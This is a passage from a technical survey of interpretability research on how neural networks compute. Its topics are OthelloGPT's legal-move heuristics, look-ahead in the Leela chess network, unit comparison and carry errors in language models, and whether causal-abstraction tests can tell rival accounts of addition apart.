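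In layer 7, the last, ablating a pattern neuron *raised* the probability of its move by 15% on average, so these neurons suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that they help even out the probabilities, which training on random games rewards.

Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. This count helps predict legal moves, because a corner can't be legal in the first few moves and is more likely to be legal later, but it doesn't determine which moves are legal in a particular position.

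Lin and colleagues' best guess is that OthelloGPT is a bag of independent heuristics, though they can't rule out that it has also learned a compact algorithm. They think heuristics could explain why the network makes mistakes. Li and colleagues report that its top choice is illegal about 0.01% of the time, whereas a program that applied the rules would never choose an illegal move.

The network gives illegal moves much more total probability than that figure might suggest. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that this total grows over the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. Both figures can be true because the network can rank a legal move first while still giving illegal moves some probability.

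### What eight layers can compute

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after every move. They work out the board after move 30 from the board after move 29, which they worked out from the board after move 28. One reader replied to Lin and colleagues that a transformer can't track the board this way.

The network can't compute every board from the one before it, because a layer can read earlier tokens only as the preceding layers left them. Suppose the network finishes its board in layer 5. At the token for move 30, layer 6 is then the first layer that can read the finished board for move 29, but the board for move 30 should already be finished by then. A component that calculates which discs to flip would need its own earlier results as input, and it can't get them in time. The network also can't use a separate layer for each update, because a game can last 60 moves and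 it has only eight layers.

The network can therefore use only partly computed information from earlier moves, such as a guess that a disc is probably "theirs". On this view, rules like the one for A4, which are usually right and can be corrected by later layers, may be close to the best method available to a network of this shape. The reader was tentative about this, and had just not been able to think of a more systematic alternative.

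The argument that the network doesn't replay the game move by move is convincing, but a compact method need not be sequential. Another reply to the study compares the problem to addition. Engineers can build an adding circuit that takes a fixed number of steps however long the numbers are, even though carrying seems to require working through the columns in order. Each part of the circuit performs a simple logical operation that doesn't look like addition. Similarly, a short program with loops could check every square for legal moves. An ordinary processor would run it as a long series of local checks, and parallel hardware could run those checks at the same time. The reply proposes asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. If so, the list may be an algorithm carried out in parallel.

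By that standard, the two stages of OthelloGPT look different. All 1,036 patterns follow from one sentence of the rules of Othello, and whenever a pattern is present, its move is legal. By contrast, some arithmetic neurons favour every answer between 150 and 180, most of which are wrong. Saying that OthelloGPT has no algorithm for finding legal moves seems to mean little more than that it doesn't check one square after another, as a person would.

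The rule for A4 is harder to explain as the product of a short description, because it gives wrong results in some positions and because such a description should have generated the same rule for other lines of squares. Reconstructing the board is therefore the better candidate for a real bag of heuristics, but Lin and colleagues have less evidence for this stage.

### How much single neurons explain

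Singh and colleagues, including Karvonen and Rager from the earlier study, tested more systematically how many neurons follow rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board that ends in a predicted activation. The questions could be about who owned a square, which move came last, and which discs that move had flipped. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions before each prediction explained over 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

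This leaves 1,135 neurons in that layer, some of which may still follow a rule. A pattern with three trapped discs involves five squares, counting the empty square and the player's own disc at the far end, so it can't be fully checked with four questions.

When Singh and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons that the trees fit well with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing these neurons or setting them to their average activations sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

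A more specific test was less favourable. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They removed the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other. For the 48 squares outside the middle sixteen, the table shows how often the move's probability fell below a given share of its original value.

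| Probability falls below | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |
| 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The effect is selective, so the trees identify neurons that matter for particular patterns. But in about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without the neurons that were supposed to make the network predict it. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms that their method misses. The results were worse for the squares next to the centre.

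Knowing the rule for when a neuron is active also isn't enough to establish what the neuron does. Of the four neurons that best matched the condition "G2 was flipped", only two wrote "G2 is theirs" to the internal board. Singh and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Jim Maar, who found circuits that carry changes in who owns a square from one move to later ones. These circuits work across the whole board, and decision trees for single neurons don't describe them. This finding weakens the view that the first stage is a collection of separate local rules.

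### Structure in the internal board

The directions from which probes read the board are more orderly than a list of rules might suggest. An ordinary set of linear probes needs 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (mine, yours or empty). Lee and colleagues asked whether these directions have common parts. Their probe learns one vector **r** for each square and one vector **f** for each state, and converts the network's activation into a table of numbers, **B**. The score for square *s* being in state *c* is

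**r**(*s*)ᵀ **B** **f**(*c*).

The same description of "mine" therefore has to work for every square. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe was still 99% accurate and had just over half as many parameters as the separate probes. Compressing the separate probes to the same size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85%. The learned vectors for squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than in two control experiments.

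Lee and colleagues claim only that the separate directions can be broken down into shared parts, not that OthelloGPT computes in this way or represents squares and states as separate parts. Their result also leaves open the steps by which the network arrives at the board, which Marr would call the process, because many irregular rules could together produce one regular representation of the board.

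What a network learns also depends on its training games. Cao and colleagues describe a study in which Vafa and colleagues tested an Othello network trained on real championship games instead of random ones. When two different openings led to the same board, this network could predict a move after one opening and reject it after the other. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, the network went on to make illegal moves in most of the games. The version trained on random games didn't have these problems, perhaps because random play exposes a network to far more varied positions.

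### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a program that searches through possible continuations, but they studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. It receives the current position directly, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board from past moves as OthelloGPT does.

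In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network could choose the knight move because it resembles moves that often work, or because the network represents the later rook move. In the second case, the network's activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

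Jenner and colleagues tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. They made a small change to each position, chosen to affect Leela's answer much more than the weaker network's, and patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the destination of the first move and the square that differed between the positions, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55.

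Three further results support look-ahead:

- One attention head often carries information from the later move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this single attention weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.
- Some heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. In longer puzzles, blocking the relevant heads from carrying information out of the later move's destination reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.
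- A probe could identify the player's later move with 92% accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network, the accuracy for the move's destination was only 15%.

This is better evidence of ordered steps than a list of neurons would be, because information about a later move affects the choice of an earlier one. But Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that Leela solves. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply is on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The researchers also don't have a precise account of how the look-ahead works.

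Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signs were weak at that distance. In positions with two good continuations, interfering with a later move in one continuation often made the chess network Leela favour the other. However, different attention heads mattered in different kinds of puzzle, and one was especially important when the line ended in checkmate. A large store of tactical patterns that mark the important squares might produce similar results, and Cruz says the evidence can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

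Leela may not play the right move even when its look-ahead finds it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a version of the logit lens to each layer and found many puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The same squares and attention head mattered, and a probe still identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

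In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play that becomes dominant in the last layers. When they altered the activations in layer 13 to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random alterations helped much less in a general set of puzzles. Since puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, almost any change that makes Leela play more aggressively might help, so the experiment doesn't identify the exact preference responsible. It does suggest that Leela's look-ahead and simpler heuristics both influence its choice of move, and that they can favour different moves.

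## How models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m

A question such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" can give a language model conflicting cues, because the number 110 favours the first length while the unit, metres, favours the second. The conflict is similar to the one in the chess puzzles that Leela gets wrong, where one influence seems to favour the winning move and another a safer move. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) used such questions to test whether models convert both quantities to a common scale or weigh rough cues about numbers and units. They looked at which answer a model prefers when the cues conflict, whereas Nikankin and colleagues analysed failures in arithmetic.

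### The exact rule

The exact procedure is to convert both quantities to the same unit and compare them. Since 110 cm is 1.1 m, 1.2 m is larger. Sasaki and colleagues use a quantity margin to measure how close a comparison is. If the numbers are *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the sizes of their units in metres are *s*₁ and *s*₂, then

margin = (log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂),

with logarithms to base 10. The first quantity is larger when the margin is positive, and the second when it is negative. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is about 1.96 and the unit difference is −2, so the margin is about −0.04. At a margin of 0.2, one quantity is about 1.6 times the other.

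Instead of converting each length, a model could check whether the ratio of the numbers (110/1.2, or about 92) is smaller than the ratio of the units (100). If it is, 110 cm is shorter. Both procedures always give the right answer, but they use different intermediate results.

### Accuracy near equality

Sasaki and colleagues tested five base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Three came from the Qwen3 family, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and two from the Olmo 3 family, with 7 and 32 billion. They also tested two instruction-trained Qwen3 models. The questions covered five unit settings: metric length, imperial length, metric mass, and mixtures of metric and imperial units for length and for mass. The numbers ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000.

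In each setting, the researchers sorted 5,000 questions into 18 groups by margin. All the models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. Questions that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder than questions that used only one system.

The fall in accuracy when quantities are almost equal doesn't show which method the models use. We would expect it if the models weighed cues, because the number and unit cues nearly cancel in these cases. But almost any imperfect method would do worst on near ties, including an exact conversion with small errors.

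The models also gave these answers without written working. Sasaki and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model trained to reason in writing often converted the units explicitly. For example, it turned 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm.

### Predicting the models' preferences

To find out which cues matter, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other, using the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. They then fitted linear regressions to 20,000 questions, giving each regression different information, and tested them on 5,000 new questions.

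The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. *R*² is the share of the variation in the model's preferences that a regression predicts. "Near equality" means a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Information in the regression | *R*², all questions | *R*², near equality |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Number difference and unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
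| Only the signs of those two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The signs indicate which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit, but not by how much. They still predict the model's preferences better than the exact margin does, especially when the two quantities are nearly equal. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that a bag of heuristics about numbers and units explains the model's behaviour better than exact conversion alone.

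The contrast near equality is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers fitted each regression to questions with margins of all sizes, then applied it to the near ties. A straight line fitted to a wide range is almost flat between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the margins were spread evenly from −10 to 10, and a model followed the exact rule, always choosing correctly with the same confidence. The exact margin would then explain 75% of the variation overall but only 3% near equality.

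The success of the signs has another possible explanation. In the metric length setting, any two different units differ by a factor of at least 10. When two lengths in different units are nearly equal, the one with the larger number must have the smaller unit, so the signs are always opposite. But the two lengths can also have the same unit, as in 1.1 m and 1.2 m. Then the unit sign is zero and the number sign gives the correct answer. The signs would therefore predict preferences well if the model was confident about pairs with matching units and undecided about the rest. Noisy conversion would produce this pattern, because pairs with matching units need no conversion.

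The results for mixed metric and imperial lengths are consistent with this explanation. That setting has eight units instead of four, so a smaller share of its pairs should have matching units. The signs had no predictive value near equality (*R*² = −0.060, slightly worse than always guessing the average), and overall they did worse than the exact margin (0.703 against 0.777). However, this setting also includes units of similar size, such as the yard and the metre, and the sign of a unit difference ignores how much the units differ, so it treats this pair like the millimetre and the kilometre. A much larger set of heuristics, including thresholds and particular pairs of units, still reached 0.636 near equality.

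A better test would use only pairs of nearly equal quantities in different units and check which kind of error is more common. If noise affects both quantities equally, the model should wrongly choose the larger number about as often as it wrongly chooses the larger unit. If the model relies on cues with unequal weights, it should mostly make one of these errors. One-sided errors wouldn't rule out conversion, though, because a wrong conversion factor also causes them. A model that treated a metre as 90 cm would convert 1.2 m to 108 cm and wrongly choose 110 cm.

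### Swapping number and unit differences

Sasaki and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the two differences internally. They used distributed alignment search, the method Feucht and colleagues had applied to questions about months, to find separate directions for the number difference and the unit difference. They took the number difference from one question and the unit difference from another, and inserted both into a third.

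For example, the number difference for 110 cm and 1.2 m is 1.96, and the unit difference for a question comparing metres with kilometres is −3. Their sum is −1.04, so after the swap the model should choose the second quantity.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the predictions for metric lengths were correct in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 50% by chance. The swaps worked best at the last token of the second quantity, where the model has just read everything it needs for the comparison. Swapping the two quantities on a common scale, or all four numbers and unit sizes separately, also worked better than chance but less well. The ranking was the same in the other models and settings the researchers tested.

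The directions took up 1,024 of the 2,560 dimensions in the model's activations, which is a large share, but the ranking also held with only 256.

These results are evidence against a procedure that converts each quantity before comparing them, but not against exact comparison, because the researchers used the exact sum of the two differences to predict each answer. In the example above, the exact sum determines the answer, while the signs conflict and don't determine it unless one cue outweighs the other. The successful swaps therefore fit the alternative exact procedure, which compares the ratio of the numbers with the ratio of the units.

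Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a cue that helps predict the model's answer but doesn't fully implement the correct rule. Formally, a comparison rule based on simple cues is a heuristic if it gives a wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. They call a weighted sum of such cues heuristic aggregation. By this definition, the number difference and the unit difference are both heuristics, because either one alone gives the wrong answer for some pairs. But adding them with equal weights gives the exact margin, so a model could combine heuristics in this sense and still compare quantities exactly.

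The paper acknowledges that its methods and findings don't uniquely identify the model's mechanism. It presents the bag of heuristics as a simpler, high-level account of the model's behaviour.

### Errors from a noisy carry

Research on addition shows in more detail how a noisy procedure can produce systematic errors. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers. Unlike the models in the earlier addition studies, Qwen3-4B writes one digit at a time from the left, so it must predict the carry from columns it hasn't yet written.

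In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Wen and colleagues define the carry potential for the hundreds column as 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. They propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some error and then rounds it down. The chance of a wrong carry is then

Q(*δ*/*σ*) + Q((1 − *δ*)/*σ*),

where *δ* is the fractional part of the carry potential, *σ* is the typical size of the noise, and Q(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. If *σ* is 0.05, an estimate of 1.51 will almost never cross a whole number. A carry potential of 0.98 is much riskier, and the model should wrongly carry 1 about a third of the time.

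The errors did cluster where the carry potential was close to a whole number. The formula fitted the error rates with an *R*² of 0.80 and a *σ* of about 0.05. At the fifth digit of the answer, which the researchers examined most closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by one. They also shifted the model's activations along a direction associated with a higher carry. In the examples they tested, a smaller shift was enough to alter the digit when the carry potential was near a whole number.

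"Noise" here means whatever makes the estimate slightly wrong, which could include many imprecise rules. It doesn't mean randomness from one run to the next. The researchers always took the model's most probable token, so the same sum should produce the same mistake each time.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that similar errors arise because a model follows a simple rule, looking only one column ahead to decide whether to carry. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there must be a carry. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the units. The rule doesn't use the units, so the model has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

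For sums of two three-digit numbers, Baeumel and colleagues calculated that this rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B got it right 94.6% to 98.0% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. The calculation overestimates the rule's accuracy because it treats the 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so the rule should succeed about 95% of the time. Three of the four measured accuracies were at least two percentage points higher, which suggests that the models use some information about the units digits.

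The errors were concentrated in sums whose tens digits add up to 9. Both the one-column rule and noise predict this, because the carry potential in such sums is always between 0.9 and 1.08. The two explanations make different predictions for sums such as 141 + 250, where the carry potential is 0.91. The one-column rule would fail on half of these, whereas noise with a *σ* of 0.05 would cause errors in about 4%. Comparing the error rates on sums like this and sums like 147 + 255, where the carry potential is 1.02, would be a better test than the overall error rate.

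### Wrong digits with the right parity

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested whether noisy carries also explain errors in multiplication. Five small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were given 16,991 problems. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, Wen and colleagues' formula fitted its errors worse than a flat line would (*R*² = −1.74).

This is stronger evidence against that formula than against noise in general. The carry potential stays below 3 when a model adds three numbers but reaches 17 for 99 × 99. The formula assumes a constant amount of noise, but a procedure might be less precise with larger carries.

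Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one. If the model had chosen wrong digits at random, this would have happened about 44% of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits have the right parity. A carry that is off by one always changes the parity, so noisy carries would produce the opposite pattern. Noisy carries may still matter in the two highest columns, where 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one, though these columns had fewer errors.

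The parity effect was weaker in the two other Qwen models, at about 68% and 70%, and did not appear in Llama-3.2-3B or Gemma-4-E2B. These last two models were also much less accurate, which may have hidden any pattern.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. They didn't examine the model's activations, so this remains a hypothesis. A rule that favours even answers, like those Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3, could preserve parity when other rules fail. Angle addition could do the same if the circle with a period of 2 were more reliable than the others. The errors are therefore better evidence that the model works out parity separately than that it uses a collection of rules to do so.

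## Whether the two accounts of addition describe the same method

The two accounts of addition could be describing the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues describe neurons in Llama 3 that respond to ranges and last digits, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe positions on circles, and a position on a circle with a period of 10 gives a number's last digit. Similarly, either a rule that favours even answers or a circle with a period of 2 would explain why most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits have the right parity. To compare the two accounts, we need to define what it takes for a network to use a given method.

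### Swapping a variable between two sums

Causal abstraction supplies such a definition. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks from earlier work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. A researcher writes the proposed method as a causal model, a short list of variables with a rule for calculating each one from those before it, and matches each variable to its own part of the network's activations. If the network uses the method, swapping a part's value between two inputs must change the output as the causal model predicts.

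Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. For a base input *b*, a source input *s* and a variable *V*, it requires

*N*(*b*; *V* ← *s*) = *A*(*b*; *V* ← *s*).

The left side of the equation is the network's answer to *b* when the part matched to *V* has the value it takes for *s*. The right side is the causal model's answer after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that satisfy the equation. Feucht and colleagues used this measure when they swapped the starting month between questions.

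We can write both accounts of addition as causal models. In the Clock model, the variables are the positions of *a* and *b* on several circles, followed by the positions of *a* + *b*. The rule model has one variable for each rule, which is either on or off, and the answer is the number with the most support.

Suppose we take 27 + 38 = 65 as the base and 14 + 29 = 43 as the source, and replace whatever carries the last digit of the base's result with its counterpart from the source. In the Clock model, the positions on the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 now come from 43, while the position on the circle with a period of 100 still comes from 65. The number that best fits these positions is 63. In the rule model, "ends in 3" switches on, "ends in 5" switches off and "between 60 and 70" stays on, which also gives 63. If the network also answered 63, that would support both models equally.

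The rule model also doesn't explain how the network combines the two numbers. A causal model may calculate a variable from earlier ones in a single step, however complicated the calculation is, so "the result ends in 5" can count as one step from 27 and 38, even though the network can't apply this rule until something has combined 7 with 8. The Clock model includes that step, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not show how GPT-J carries it out.

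### Rules as positions on a circle

A simple formula shows how a neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose a neuron's activation for a result *r* is

max(0, cos(36° × (*r* − 5))),

and its output vector favours answers in the same pattern. The activation is 1 when the result ends in 5, about 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, about 0.31 when it ends in 3 or 7, and 0 otherwise. This neuron follows a smooth wave around the circle with a period of 10.

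The labelling method of Nikankin and colleagues, which ranks sums by how much the neuron contributes to the correct answer, would turn this wave into a rule. The top tenth would all have results ending in 5, so the neuron would score 1 for "the result ends in 5". It would also score about 0.6 for "the result is odd", which is at the threshold, because three of the five last digits that activate it are odd.

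Neurons in GPT-J show signs of fitting both accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark found 693 neurons that account for 80% of the direct effect that the model's important neurons have on the logits. These neurons typically raise and lower the logits of the candidate answers in a repeating pattern. When a neuron's input depends mainly on the position of *a* + *b* on one circle, its effect on the logits often repeats with that circle's period. A neuron that does this with a period of 10 acts much like a rule about the last digit. However, simple sine waves don't describe these effects on the logits well, so describing them with circles may lose details that a list of rules would keep.

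The match is closer in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues found two parity neurons in layer 18. Neuron 10297 responds when one number is even and the other is odd, and neuron 1712 responds when both are even. Each addition neuron in that layer writes to the circle with the same period as its own, so these two write to the circle with period 2.

Neuron 1712 also suggests that rules may operate before and after the circles. "Both numbers are even" is a rule about the inputs, like the "6 + 9" lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it helps produce a position for the sum. A later neuron for "the result ends in 5" could then use that position.

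The neurons' layers fit this explanation. Nikankin and colleagues took the same number of neurons from each layer from 16 to 31 in Llama 3. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, the sum becomes available after layer 18. If the timing is the same in both models, about four-fifths of these neurons come after the model has added the numbers. Much of the bag of heuristics would then be the Clock's last stage, which turns a position into logits.

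Nikankin and colleagues also treat the two accounts as at least partly compatible. They discuss a 2024 study by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues, which found that a language model uses Fourier features to add. They call this finding "only a partial view" because many other features are involved, along with heuristics that rely on the Fourier features.

### Rules that circles don't easily explain

Some range rules need more than the circles in the helix. Neuron 12439 in Llama 3 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. The circle with a period of 100 puts 65, 165 and 265 at the same point, so a neuron that used only this circle would respond to three separate ranges. A circle with a period of 200 would be enough, because a wave that peaks at 165 doesn't peak again until 365, and the results stop at 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 200 was a common period in the numbers that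 GPT-J's neurons promote, and suggest that it may separate numbers below 100 from those above.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile for rules about remainders. The labelling method includes remainders on division by 3, 7, 11 and 13, and one multiplication neuron favours multiples of 13. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for every period from 1 to 150 on addition problems, and reliably recovered only periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None of these circles groups numbers by their remainder on division by 3 or 13. Either Llama 3 has representations that the probes missed, or the neurons for these remainders work in some other way.

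How well a rule about a single number fits the Clock depends on the layer in which it occurs. The neuron that responds when the second number leaves a remainder of 5 to 25 on division by 50 covers one arc of a circle with a period of 50. In an early layer, it could help combine the two numbers. The Clock does not need the second number once the position of the sum is available, so such a rule in a late layer would be evidence of an additional mechanism.

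The pattern "1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place" is easier to explain, because a neuron could take its input from both a rough size and a last digit. The pattern "the two numbers are equal" is harder to explain. In subtraction, it means that the result is 0. When the model is adding, it depends on the difference between the numbers, which the Clock never calculates. A Pizza-like method would give some information about whether the numbers are equal, because the average of two points on a circle is farthest from the center when the points coincide.

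The two accounts are hardest to reconcile for multiplication and division. Adding the angles for *a* and *b* gives the position of *a* + *b*, and subtracting them gives *a* − *b*, but no such step gives *a* × *b*. The helix also preserved less of what GPT-J needed for multiplication and division than for addition. Yet in Llama 3, the operations share many of their important neurons. One explanation is that the operations combine numbers in different ways and then use many of the same neurons to produce the answer. The overlap alone doesn't establish this, because a neuron could be important to two operations for different reasons.

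Both accounts also leave part of the computation unexplained. Some of the important neurons in Llama 3 match no rule, and the waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the inputs of GPT-J's neurons preserve only part of the model's performance. A neuron that combines several periods could have an activation map with no pattern that a person would recognise. Fitting waves to the unlabelled neurons in Llama 3 would show whether some of them belong to the circles.

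Finally, the two studies mostly cover different sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100, while Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300. Only 11% of the possible pairs in that larger range have both numbers below 100. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. They also point out that some neurons in Llama 3 have activation patterns unlike any they saw in GPT-J. The Clock could therefore describe two-digit addition in GPT-J well but miss much of what Llama 3 does with larger numbers.

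### Many explanations for one small network

Even if every neuron fitted both accounts, causal tests might not favour either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such tests lead to a single explanation. They used networks small enough to check a very large number of possibilities.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logical steps can compute XOR in more than one way. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then combine the results.

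Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on this network with interchange interventions. Both algorithms achieved perfect accuracy, and the researchers found 159 ways of matching their variables to the network's neurons. They also tried looking for circuits first and then interpreting them, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

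The problem of multiple explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one matching that passed the interchange test. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

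Language models may be less ambiguous than these networks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, and a language model learns far more than four tasks. Tests on addition can also be much more demanding. XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so there are 16 pairs of base and source. The 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 make 100 million pairs, and an incorrect model is less likely to predict them all by chance. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks they don't needs to show why.

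The two accounts of addition agree because the variables of one largely determine the variables of the other, and more swaps of the same kind wouldn't change that. This is a bigger concern than the possibility that they agree by luck. Sasaki and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with lengths and weights, where rival sets of variables all worked better than chance but one worked best.

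Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a system. On this view, the choice between the rules account and the circles account matters only if they make different predictions.

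### When the matching does the work

Another weakness of interchange interventions is that researchers are free to choose how variables match activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this matching an alignment map. The map translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variables of the causal model. After a swap, the inverse map turns the altered coordinates back into activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be simple.

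Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers swaps between values that real inputs produce. Its main conditions are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that in every layer each possible output can be reached from some activation. The researchers argue that language models nearly meet both.

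For example, a researcher might test whether a network uses the column method that children learn. If the activations identify 27 and 38, a complicated map can compute the carry itself and store it in one of the new coordinates. When the researcher swaps the carry, the map can convert the new value into whichever activations make the network give the answer that the column method predicts. The test would then succeed even if the network never carries.

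The experiments suggest that such maps can be found in practice. In one task, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to answer yes if the inputs matched within both pairs or within neither. Intervention accuracy for two proposed algorithms fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps that could only rotate or reflect the activations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with maps that were neural networks. The most complicated map exceeded 80% accuracy even before the network was trained.

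Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. The two smallest models never learned the task. Yet with a complicated map, the algorithm had perfect intervention accuracy in randomly initialized models of every size.

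The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. The proof doesn't apply to them, and in the largest Pythia model their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model improved. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not justify it formally, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Some features may also be nonlinear, and a linear map would miss those. The researchers recommend deciding case by case.

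Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. When the test sentences contained names that weren't in the map's training data, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names that didn't apply to others.

The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B meets these standards fairly well. Feucht and colleagues used linear maps that isolated at most 16 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. They also swapped activations between ordinary sums and questions about months, and a map that had only memorised one kind of question would probably have failed this test. A linear map can still capture a circle, because it can isolate the plane in which the circle lies. The maps that Sasaki and colleagues used for quantities covered a much larger share of the model's dimensions, so the maps themselves could have contributed more to the result.

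But simple maps can't be used to decide between rules and circles, because the same plane contains both the last digit and the position on the circle. They also don't remove the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found when they matched variables to groups of whole neurons, without rotating the activations. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as evidence that whatever an explanation leaves out has no causal role, a standard that neither account of addition meets yet.

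### Experiments that could separate them

Removing the neurons for one period at a time would test the Clock more directly. For 27 + 38, suppose again that each circle scores a candidate by the cosine of its angular distance from 65, and that all the circles have equal weight. The table shows how much higher 65 scores than three wrong answers with one circle removed.

| Circle removed | Lead over 66 | Lead over 67 | Lead over 75 |
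|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88 | 2.51 | 0.19 |
| Period 2 | 0.88 | 2.51 | 0.19 |
| Period 5 | 2.19 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Period 10 | 2.69 | 1.82 | 0.19 |
| Period 100 | 2.88 | 2.50 | 0 |

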